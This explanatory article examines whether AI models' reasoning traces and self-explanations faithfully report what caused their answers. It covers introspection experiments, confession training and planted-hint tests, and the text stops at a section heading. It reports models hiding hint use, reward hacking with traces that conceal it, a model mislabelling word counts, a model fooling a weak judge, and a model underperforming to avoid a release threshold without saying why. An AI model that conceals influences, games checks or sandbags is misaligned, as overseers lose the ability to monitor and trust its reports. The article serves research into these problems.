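# Asking AI models to explain their reasoning: how faithful the answers are, and why providers limit what can be asked

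## What a user can see of a model's reasoning

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They take in text and produce more text, such as an answer, a diagnosis or a piece of code. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, it nearly always replies with well-written reasons. Many current models also write out working before they answer, sometimes pages of it. A doctor or a loan officer who has to act on the answer will want to rely on the reasons or the working. Whether they can depends on whether that text correctly reports what produced the answer. A separate question is why the companies that sell access to the strongest models withhold the fullest version of the working and sometimes decline requests to repeat it. Both questions are hard to discuss when people use "the reasoning" to mean several different things.

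### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces, each with its own number. To produce the next token, the program performs a very long series of arithmetic operations on the numbers of all the tokens so far, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

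Whatever the model has already written is therefore part of the input for what it writes next. Developers make use of this by training reasoning models to write out their working before the answer, so that the answer depends on the working as well as on the question. This working is the reasoning trace; researchers also call it the chain of thought, and companies call it thinking. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, says the trace helps by serving as scratch work, without which a model would have to get everything right on the first try and could not check a result or change its approach.

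The trace is ordinary text, as can be seen in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. OpenAI (2025) published the exact format in which these models write, using the question "What is 2 + 2?" as an example. The output begins with a marker that announces a channel, the channel's name, "analysis", and a marker that opens the text. The trace follows: *User asks: "What is 2 + 2?" Simple arithmetic. Provide answer.* An end marker closes the trace, and a new message in a channel named "final" gives the answer, "2 + 2 = 4."

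OpenAI also prints this output as the model produces it, as a row of 36 numbers. Eighteen of them are the trace, eight are the answer, and the other ten are markers and labels. The number 17 stands for the digit 2 in both the trace and the answer, so the model has no special language for its working. The programmer Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning* that a small piece of software then looks for the markers and sends whatever follows "analysis" to a separate stream. The model puts its working in the right channel only because it learned that convention in training, and he notes that models sometimes break it.

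### Four things called the reasoning

One example in Anthropic's guide is a request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The answer is 21, and someone who asks for "the reasoning" behind it could mean any of four things.

The model's **computation**, the numerical operations inside it, produces the answer. Anyone who holds the model's weights can record every number in the computation, but nobody can simply read it, because no number carries a label such as "divide 1071 by 462". Researchers have methods for finding structure in these numbers, but they are still some way from a full account. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) judge that identifying the key factors behind an answer would take significant advances in the field.

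The **reasoning trace** is what Claude wrote before it wrote "21". Anthropic, which runs the model, has the full text, but no setting lets customers see it. Programmers who build on Claude receive an encrypted copy, which they can't read but send back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic says in *Preserved thinking* that it withholds the full text to prevent distillation, which is training another model on Claude's outputs so that it acquires Claude's abilities. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its hosted models. Both companies charge for the full length of the trace, and OpenAI reports the number of tokens, which ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Outsiders can read the whole trace only with an open-weight model such as gpt-oss.

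A model's reasoning trace shows only part of its computation. The model runs a complete round of arithmetic to produce each token of the trace, and the reader sees only the token. Bürger and colleagues point out that a trace would have to transcribe the entire calculation to state every influence on the answer, so readers can expect it to name the main factors at most. In an earlier post, written when it showed Claude's trace to users, Anthropic said that words might be unable to describe why a model behaves in a certain way.

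A reader also cannot easily tell which lines of a trace affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took a model's trace for a competition geometry problem and had the model continue it many times from each line, to measure how each line changed the chance of reaching the original answer. In one line the model suggested that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and in a later one that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two lines read almost alike. The earlier one did not change the chance, but the later one, which uncovered a sign error in those coordinates, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

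The **reasoning summary** is the version that a paying user may see. For the divisor question, Anthropic shows a summary that names the Euclidean algorithm and gives three divisions: 1071 is 2 × 462 with 147 left over, 462 is 3 × 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is 7 × 21 exactly. The last divisor, 21, is the answer. Anthropic has a different model from the one that answered the question condense the trace into this summary. On its recent models, customers get an empty field unless they ask for the summary. OpenAI also supplies summaries only on request. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), the summarising model it uses for ChatGPT also blocks harmful content. Google's *Gemini thinking* calls the equivalent thought summaries.

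Users can easily mistake a summary for the trace itself, because it may well be written in the first person. OpenAI's sample summary for "What is the capital of France?" is more than seventy words long, while the answer is six. The summary describes, in the first person, deciding to be brief and considering adding a hint of Parisian charm.

Finally, the user can type "How did you get 21?" and receive an **after-the-fact explanation**. Any user can get this text and see all of it. But the model generates it as new text, token by token like any other, from the conversation so far, which may not include the trace. OpenAI tells programmers who run gpt-oss to delete the trace once the model has given its final answer. Its hosted models from before GPT-5.6 also leave out earlier reasoning by default, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it. Anthropic's newer models keep earlier traces in the context,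 and its older ones drop them. A model may therefore have to explain an answer with no record of its own working, and the user may not know this.

### Justifying an answer and reporting its cause

Suppose a user asks the model how it got 21, and it replies that 1071 is 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, that they share a 3 and a 7, and that 3 × 7 is 21. Every step is correct, and the reply would justify the answer even if the model had guessed it. But the reply seems to be false as an account of how the model got the answer, since the summary describes dividing and taking remainders and never mentions prime factors.

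One of the standard definitions in the field makes this distinction. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu, who defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that it accurately describes the model's decision-making. She warns against confusing this with a sound argument for the task's solution, which is independent of how the model reached its answer. People explain things for both purposes, among others. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion as one use of human explanation, alongside teaching and assigning blame.

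Whether a person needs a sound argument or a true report of what caused the model's answer depends on what they want to find out. Someone who only wants to know whether 21 is correct can check the factorisation without knowing how the model reached it. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know whether their postcode counted against them needs a true report of the cause. The bank's model might give an excellent case for refusal that doesn't show whether the postcode played a part, and the applicant can't check a report of the cause by going over the argument.

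### Faithful, plausible and monitorable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the process behind the model's output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. They describe a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, presumably worse than no explanation, because it gives the judge unfounded confidence.

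Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a tool that supposedly highlights the parts of a text on which a model relied, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. The highlights would help people spot the model's mistakes but reveal nothing about how it works. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these rest on different assumptions and may not all measure the same thing. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and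 Goldberg therefore suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

*Monitorability* is a newer term, used mainly in AI safety research. Bürger and colleagues adopt the definition from Guan and colleagues (2026), "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The monitor is a person or another model, and it usually reads the trace, although the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly to include what an overseer can learn from a system's actions and outputs. The property might be what the model does, which steps it takes on the way, or what influenced it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as distinct from faithfulness because the aim is to catch dangerous actions, which requires the trace to contain the incriminating part in a form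 that a monitor can read.

An invented case shows how plausibility, faithfulness and monitorability differ. A firm gives a model ten CVs and asks whom to interview, and the model has a strong tendency to pick whichever CV comes first in the file. Asked why, it replies that this candidate has the most relevant experience. This explanation is plausible, and may even be true of the candidate, but it is unfaithful because it omits the influence of the order. If the model had replied that it picked the CV at the top of the file, the explanation would have been faithful, but the firm might well have thought the model was malfunctioning. Now suppose that the trace always contains long notes on the first CV and a single line on each of the others, with no mention of their order. A monitor who reads those notes can predict the choice before the model gives its answer. The trace is therefore highly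 monitorable for the choice, but not for the influence of the order, since nothing in the notes would lead a reader to suspect it.

Something close to this happens in practice. Bürger and colleagues gave models a difficult medical-diagnosis task and compared how often the models reached the correct diagnosis with and without a given fact in the patient's file. They focused on cases that a model could not get right without first writing a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers, and another clinical attribute at least 24%, yet the traces almost never mentioned either influence. Because these are rates over many answers, the comparison cannot show whether the patient's sex influenced the particular diagnosis a doctor is reading.

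## How far to trust an explanation given after the answer

Users who want to know why a model gave an answer usually ask it. Any model will give an explanation, often a clear and sensible one, but nobody can tell from the wording alone whether it is faithful. It therefore helps to know what information the model has when it writes the explanation.

### What happens when a user asks why

When a user asks "Why did you say that?", the model writes new text from the conversation so far, which may no longer include its reasoning trace. It cannot consult a log of what caused the answer, because no such log exists.

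In training, the model learned from human writing how people explain things. People who recommend a restaurant mention the food and the price, and people who have done a sum describe the method they learned at school. From these patterns, the model can write a suitable explanation using only the question and the answer, even if someone else gave the answer.

A model can still use some of its earlier computation when it explains an answer. For each token in a text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and it uses the activations of earlier tokens when it writes later ones. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model reporting on its own answer can use these activations, including those for reasoning it never put into words. They did not know how much this improves the report. If the provider has deleted the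 trace, the activations for the trace are gone too.

A model might base its explanation on the computation that produced its answer, or it might write what a person would say in its place. To find out which, researchers need to compare the explanation with an independent account of that computation.

### The sum of 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) obtained such an account for a two-digit addition by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit inside a model is usually involved in many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a stand-in for much of the model that was easier to interpret, built from 30 million components called features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers could then trace which features had strengthened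 or weakened which others on the way to an answer, and draw these influences as a diagram.

For 36 + 59, the diagram contains two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get a number near 92. The other works out only the last digit. It has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised table and gives a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

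The researchers then asked Claude for the sum in one word, and when it answered "95", they asked how it got that. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They traced this answer too and found the same features active as before. The explanation is right that the model combined the 6 and the 9, but the method in the diagram has no step for carrying a 1 or adding the tens.

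Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, but it learned to do sums by a different process, in which training adjusted its internal numbers until it gave the right answers. Neither process required the explanation to match the method.

The two paths were found in a stand-in that only approximates the model, so the researchers treat a diagram of them as a hypothesis and test it by changing the real model's activations. They tested the table entry for 6 and 9 in an unexpected place. The same feature was active when Claude was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to work out the year, 1995. When they replaced that feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

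The researchers acknowledge that the method has serious limits. It gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those cases, the diagrams capture a small fraction of what the model does, and the method does not explain how the model chooses which earlier tokens to use. It is therefore better at showing that the two paths exist than at ruling out other contributions. Other models may add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix, which also differs from the method children learn at school.

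### People also misreport their reasons

Psychologists had found something similar in people long before. Researchers still cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper "Telling more than we can know" for the finding that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. This is called confabulation, and it does not imply an intention to deceive. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, summarise the theory as saying that people can detect that something unusual has happened in their thinking, but fill in what it was only afterwards.

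Later studies of people have had mixed results. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, cite several that compared how much weight people said they gave to different features of their options with the weights their choices implied. Some found the reports accurate. The highest correlation in this literature is about 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

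People can explain an answer sincerely and fluently and still be wrong about how they reached it. There is more reason to doubt a model's explanation. A pupil who describes carrying the 1 has probably carried it, but a model can learn that description from thousands of pupils without learning to do what they did. It will also have learned from explanations in which people were wrong about their own reasons.

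### Testing whether models can detect their own states

Several research groups have tried to find out whether models can access their own internal states or only make good guesses about them. In 2024 Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict how it would respond to a prompt without producing the response. After training on this task, each model predicted its own responses better than other models could, even when the others had learned from examples of its behaviour. This suggests that the model had information about itself that an outside observer lacked. But as Binder and colleagues acknowledged, the model may have worked out its response internally and then reported on it. In that case, a model could predict its answer correctly and still be unable to explain how it reached it.

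In a more direct test at Anthropic, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) put a known "thought" into a model and asked whether the model noticed it. To make the thought, Lindsey recorded the model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words, leaving a pattern that represented bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it and asked it to say whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activations while it read this question and replied.

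Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected the injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was injected at the best strength and at the best point in the computation, about two-thirds of the way through. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported one. It also reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it cannot have inferred the injection from its own reply.

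The ability was fragile. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injection. When the model did notice, it often added details, such as that the thought seemed "overly intense". Lindsey warns that it may have made these details up even though the detection was real.

Other groups soon repeated the experiment on open-weight models, where they could test much more. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source (2025)* raised the worry that an injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey had checked for this with unrelated questions and found no such increase. Lederman and Mahowald checked more thoroughly, using 821 concepts and two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In one of the settings that worked well for detection, Qwen under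 injection said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In many settings, the models were also about as likely to say yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. A genuine effect remained in some settings, where the models detected their own injections more often than they agreed to any of these claims.

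Lederman and Mahowald also found that detecting an injection and identifying it are different abilities. At the best point in the computation, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, counting only coherent replies, but neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time. Three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names were "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's findings because the model detects something unusual and then gives a plausible-sounding account of what it is.

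Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how this works in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. They too found that detection and naming rely on largely separate parts of the model. Before its later stages of training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, which they could test at each stage of training, the ability to tell the difference first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. When they disabled the part of Gemma that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Models may therefore have more access to their internal states than their ordinary replies show, perhaps because training teaches them to deny having thoughts.

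The wording of the prompt can change the result just as much. In *Latent Introspection (2026)*, Llama 70B was right 75.2% of the time without a background document and 37.9% of the time with one favourable to introspection, while a Qwen model improved with the same kind of document.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make the most basic criticism. In the original experiment, every injection also put the model in an unusual state, so a model that could only detect strangeness would get a perfect score. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported these as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible reply, Llama performed close to chance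 and Qwen mostly said nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the experiments have not yet established introspection in models, not that models lack it. They could not run the test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations. But Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while also naming a word injected over it, so Claude may be better than the models they tested at separating text from injected thoughts.

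These experiments are only modestly encouraging for someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer. They show some causal connection between a model's internal state and what it says about that state. But they disturb that state artificially, their results depend heavily on the prompt, and they mostly test whether the model can report that something happened, which is easier than reporting why.

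Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what users ask. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, Claude was more likely to say that it had meant it. Adding the pattern afterwards did not have a similar effect, so Claude's answer depended on its earlier internal state. Claude then invented an explanation for why "bread" had come to mind.

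### Training models to report more accurately

If models don't explain themselves well by default, developers might train them to. But to know which explanations to reward, developers need to know what caused the model's answer. Researchers have found three ways around this problem.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for reasons the researchers had set. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. They then trained the models on 50 of each character's choices without showing them the weights. Because the weights were random, and Macbeth might well prefer low ceilings, the models could not guess them from common sense.

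Plunkett and colleagues worked out from 5,000 new choices which weights each model was actually using, and asked it in separate conversations to report them. The reports correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not learned these preferences. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

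This improvement carried over to preferences that the models already had. For 100 new characters and new kinds of choice, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model, not far below the best human result. The researchers tested only how the models weighed attributes, and they leave open whether the models were introspecting or had learned to report the weights while learning the weights themselves. A correlation of 0.71 also leaves about half the variation in the weights unexplained, so any one report can still be badly wrong. The models were also describing how they would make a kind of decision, which is easier to check than why they made a particular one.

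In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used experiments on a model to establish the correct explanations of its behavior. In the task closest to a user's question, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether removing it changed the model's answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the result. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the result exactly 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without this training, which seldom predicted that the hint would matter. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same training, predicted Qwen's results exactly only 58.1% of the time, which suggests that Qwen has some advantage in explaining itself.

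The researchers found the same pattern when they asked what would happen if they replaced some of the model's activations with those from another prompt. The trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 64.0% of the time, Llama 54.1% and untrained Qwen 5.0%. In a third task, models had to describe what kind of text a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B responds to. A trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B did better than both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama 3 8B, an older version of the same model, did just as well, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

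The training carried over to new examples within each task, and in the feature task it also carried over to kinds of activation that were not in the training data. But Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each type of question, so their results don't show that a model trained to report the effect of hints would be any better at answering an open "why?". They recommend validating such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

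OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, the confession, when a system message asks for one. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts or difficult decisions. This is a narrower task than explaining the answer, and it doesn't require a correct account of what caused it. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault never lowers the answer's score, so training gives the model no incentive to hide it.

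In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences to make them look right, but the first has only 11 words. It wrote in its confession that it had tried to alternate the counts and failed.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were designed to provoke cheating, made-up facts and other faults, and that differed from those in its training. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved, so it isn't the share of faults that went unconfessed. When OpenAI deliberately trained the model with a judge that was bad at counting words, the model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions still became more accurate. Barak and colleagues argue that this is because confessing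 is easier than keeping up a deception, since the model can point to what it did wrong and the judge can easily check it.

In a confession, a model mainly reports whether it followed its instructions, and the confession is weaker evidence of why it behaved as it did. Barak and colleagues published further results on confessions in January 2026. In one test, the model had a motive to do badly because it had read that developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. The researchers also tested monitors that looked for the influence of a hint or a bias, and in many cases those given confessions did worse than those given the reasoning trace. Barak and colleagues observe that a model may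 confess honestly to what people ask about and still not mention something that nobody thought to ask about.

### What such an explanation is good for

An explanation given after the answer can be useful even when it is a poor guide to how the model reached that answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 justifies the answer 95, and a child could learn to add from it. If a model recommends a contract clause on the grounds that it limits liability for late delivery, a lawyer can read the clause to check. The lawyer's confidence should then come from the clause, not from how fluently the model explained it.

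Asking for an explanation is also an easy way to find mistakes. A user can ask which of the original instructions the answer failed to meet, much as OpenAI does with its confessions. A model without that training may miss some faults, so a report of no faults is weak evidence that the answer has none. But an admitted fault is worth following up, because checking one specific problem takes much less work than searching the whole answer.

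The explanation can also suggest what to test. Plunkett and colleagues see self-reports as a source of hypotheses about a model's internal processes. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose comparing a model's description of itself with its behaviour on other inputs. If a model says that it would refuse one request but accept another, a user can make both requests to check. Similarly, if the bank's model says that the rejected loan applicant was refused because of a low income and not the postcode, the bank can run the application again with a different postcode, in a new conversation where the model cannot see its earlier explanation.

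## Planting a hint to see whether the explanation admits it

To check a model's account of its answer, a tester needs to know at least one thing that influenced the answer, and one way to be sure of this is to add the influence to the question. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, then answers B when the tester adds a remark that a professor favours B. The remark, called a **planted hint**, probably caused the change, so a faithful account of the second answer would mention it. Testers can look for that mention in the reasoning trace, the reply or an explanation given afterwards, though most studies look at the trace.

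### The procedure and the arithmetic

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the question plain and record the answer.
2. In a new conversation, ask it again with a hint towards an answer the model did not give.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted one.
4. Count how many of the accounts in those cases mention the hint.

The admission rate is the share of cases in which the explanation admits using the hint. The tester counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer, because in the others it had no visible effect to report. Many researchers use only hints towards wrong answers, which a model is less likely to reach on its own.

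Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 four-option questions, then repeats each one with an added sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." The sentence always names an option the model did not choose the first time. On 200 questions, the model switches to the professor's option. It mentions the professor in its trace in 63 of those cases, so the raw admission rate is 63 ÷ 200, or 31.5%.

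Some of the 200 answers would have moved anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If the professor had no effect on an answer, a trace that doesn't mention the professor has left nothing out. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, the study against which later ones usually compare themselves. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, give the formula, which in words is:

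admission rate = (1/α) × (accounts that mention the hint ÷ answers that moved to it), up to a maximum of 1

The factor α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of moves to the hinted option that were not due to chance. A tester can estimate it from the answers that changed to an option other than the hinted one. If 40 answers moved to the other two options, an average of 20 each, about 20 probably moved to the hinted option by chance too. The hint then accounts for about 180 of the 200 moves to that option, so α is 0.9 and the corrected rate is 31.5% ÷ 0.9, or 35%.

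The correction matters more when the hint is weak. If only 50 answers had moved to the hinted option and 40 elsewhere, 20 of the 50 would be due to chance. α would then be 0.6, and the correction would raise the raw rate by two-thirds based on a rough estimate. Open-ended questions largely avoid this problem. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), the planted answer is 0.24609375, which a model is unlikely to give by accident.

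An admission rate describes a set of answers. To test a single question, someone has to ask it several times with the hint and several times without, check whether the hint makes the hinted answer clearly more common, and then read the explanations given for that answer to find out if they mention the hint.

### The first results

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They prompted GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to write out their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter afterward, and their explanations never mentioned the ordering. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments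 for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, repeated the test on two reasoning models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Three kinds were innocent. They told the model that a professor favoured an answer or that it had given that answer before, or they arranged the options in a visual pattern. The other three supplied the answer in data attached to the question, in the code of the program that would grade the response, or as information obtained through unauthorised access to the system. According to VentureBeat, some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong.

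*Reasoning for No Reason* reports that when the models appeared to rely on a hint, Claude's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. The rates were lower on harder questions. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models can learn to do this in reinforcement learning because developers reward the attempts that score well. The experiment looked at models that had learned through such training to use hints more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time, so searching the traces for an admission would have missed nearly all of this cheating.

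*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports a similar but less stark result. In its three settings, models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit shortcuts mentioned them inconsistently, and generally in passing. The shortcuts were simple enough to take without writing anything down, so whether a model mentioned them in its reasoning trace depended on its habits.

### How much the rates vary

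Young's own experiment in *Lie to Me* covered twelve open-weight reasoning models. It used 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and the same six kinds of hint, all pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The five kinds that added text changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the traces for these answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

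The kind of hint mattered nearly as much:

| What the added text claimed | Answers that moved | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
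| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models mentioned the social pressures least often in their traces and the hints that involved breaking rules most often, perhaps because developers train models to flag ethical violations. Young had expected inconspicuous hints, such as the attached data, to go unacknowledged most often. Acknowledgment rates also varied widely within a model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint in 96.4% of cases and the professor hint in 24.2%, so a high overall rate doesn't guarantee that a model will acknowledge the particular influence a user is worried about.

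DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader standard, and the hosted version of the model may have changed. His formula also doesn't correct for chance, but that cannot explain his higher figure, because the correction can only raise a rate.

Models credited casual hints much less often. Luo and colleagues added offhand remarks, such as "I keep coming back to 'beautiful skin'", to 2,000 questions and tested two smaller models. Qwen3.5-9B credited the remark in 22.5% of the answers it changed, and Gemma-4-12B in 12.0%. When the researchers told the models to ignore any opinion the user expressed, those rates fell to 1.9% and zero among the answers the remarks still changed. Such an instruction may reduce a remark's influence, but the model is unlikely to report any influence that remains.

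Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested newer commercial models in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They gave each of eleven models 60 GPQA questions that it could usually answer, with a wrong answer planted in a tag beside the question. Every model chose the planted answer more often with the tag than without it. To measure unreported influence, the researchers took the share of questions on which a model followed the tag without mentioning it, and subtracted the share on which it chose the same answer with no tag. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. Outsiders cannot read GPT-5.5's full reasoning trace, so the model may have mentioned some of the hints in text the researchers never saw.

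These figures are percentages of all questions, not just of the answers that changed, so they can't be compared with Chen and colleagues' 25%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that eleven models mentioned a hint 20.7% of the time. That figure isn't comparable either, because its total includes every question on which a model ignored the hint and answered correctly.

### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the reply

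Most users of commercial models never see the trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, went back to the same twelve models and searched their traces and their replies separately for keywords such as "professor" or "unauthorized". Of 10,506 answers that followed a hint:

- 55.4% had a keyword in the trace but not in the reply
- 32.4% had one in both
- 11.8% had one in neither
- 0.5% had one only in the reply

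About a third of the replies referred to the hint, while 88% of cases had a reference in the reply, the trace or both. The share of hints that appeared only in the trace was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. For gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the traces contained a keyword, but none of the 819 replies did.

Much of this gap has an innocent cause. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and in the most common pattern, a long trace ended in a single-letter reply, which gives no reasons, true or false. The keyword search is also more likely to find matches in long texts, because Young's list includes words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can appear in thousands of words of working without referring to the hint.

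Some replies did give reasons, but not the ones in the trace. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supports option B. Its reply supported the hinted option D with an argument found nowhere in the trace, that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on the catheter. Young found such cases by reading about 60 examples by hand, so their frequency is unknown.

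When a user can see only the reply, its failure to mention an influence is weak evidence that the influence played no part. A mention is more informative, since all but 48 of the 3,450 replies that referred to the hint came with a trace that also referred to it.

Asking the model directly does not reliably show whether a hint influenced its answer either. After each question, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. In 99.4% of cases, the model said it had noticed one. But this is a leading question, and a model can notice a hint without being influenced by it. Telling the model in advance to look for hints and report them also does not help. With that instruction, the models' accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and the rate at which they followed wrong hints rose by 23.7 points.

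### What counts as a mention

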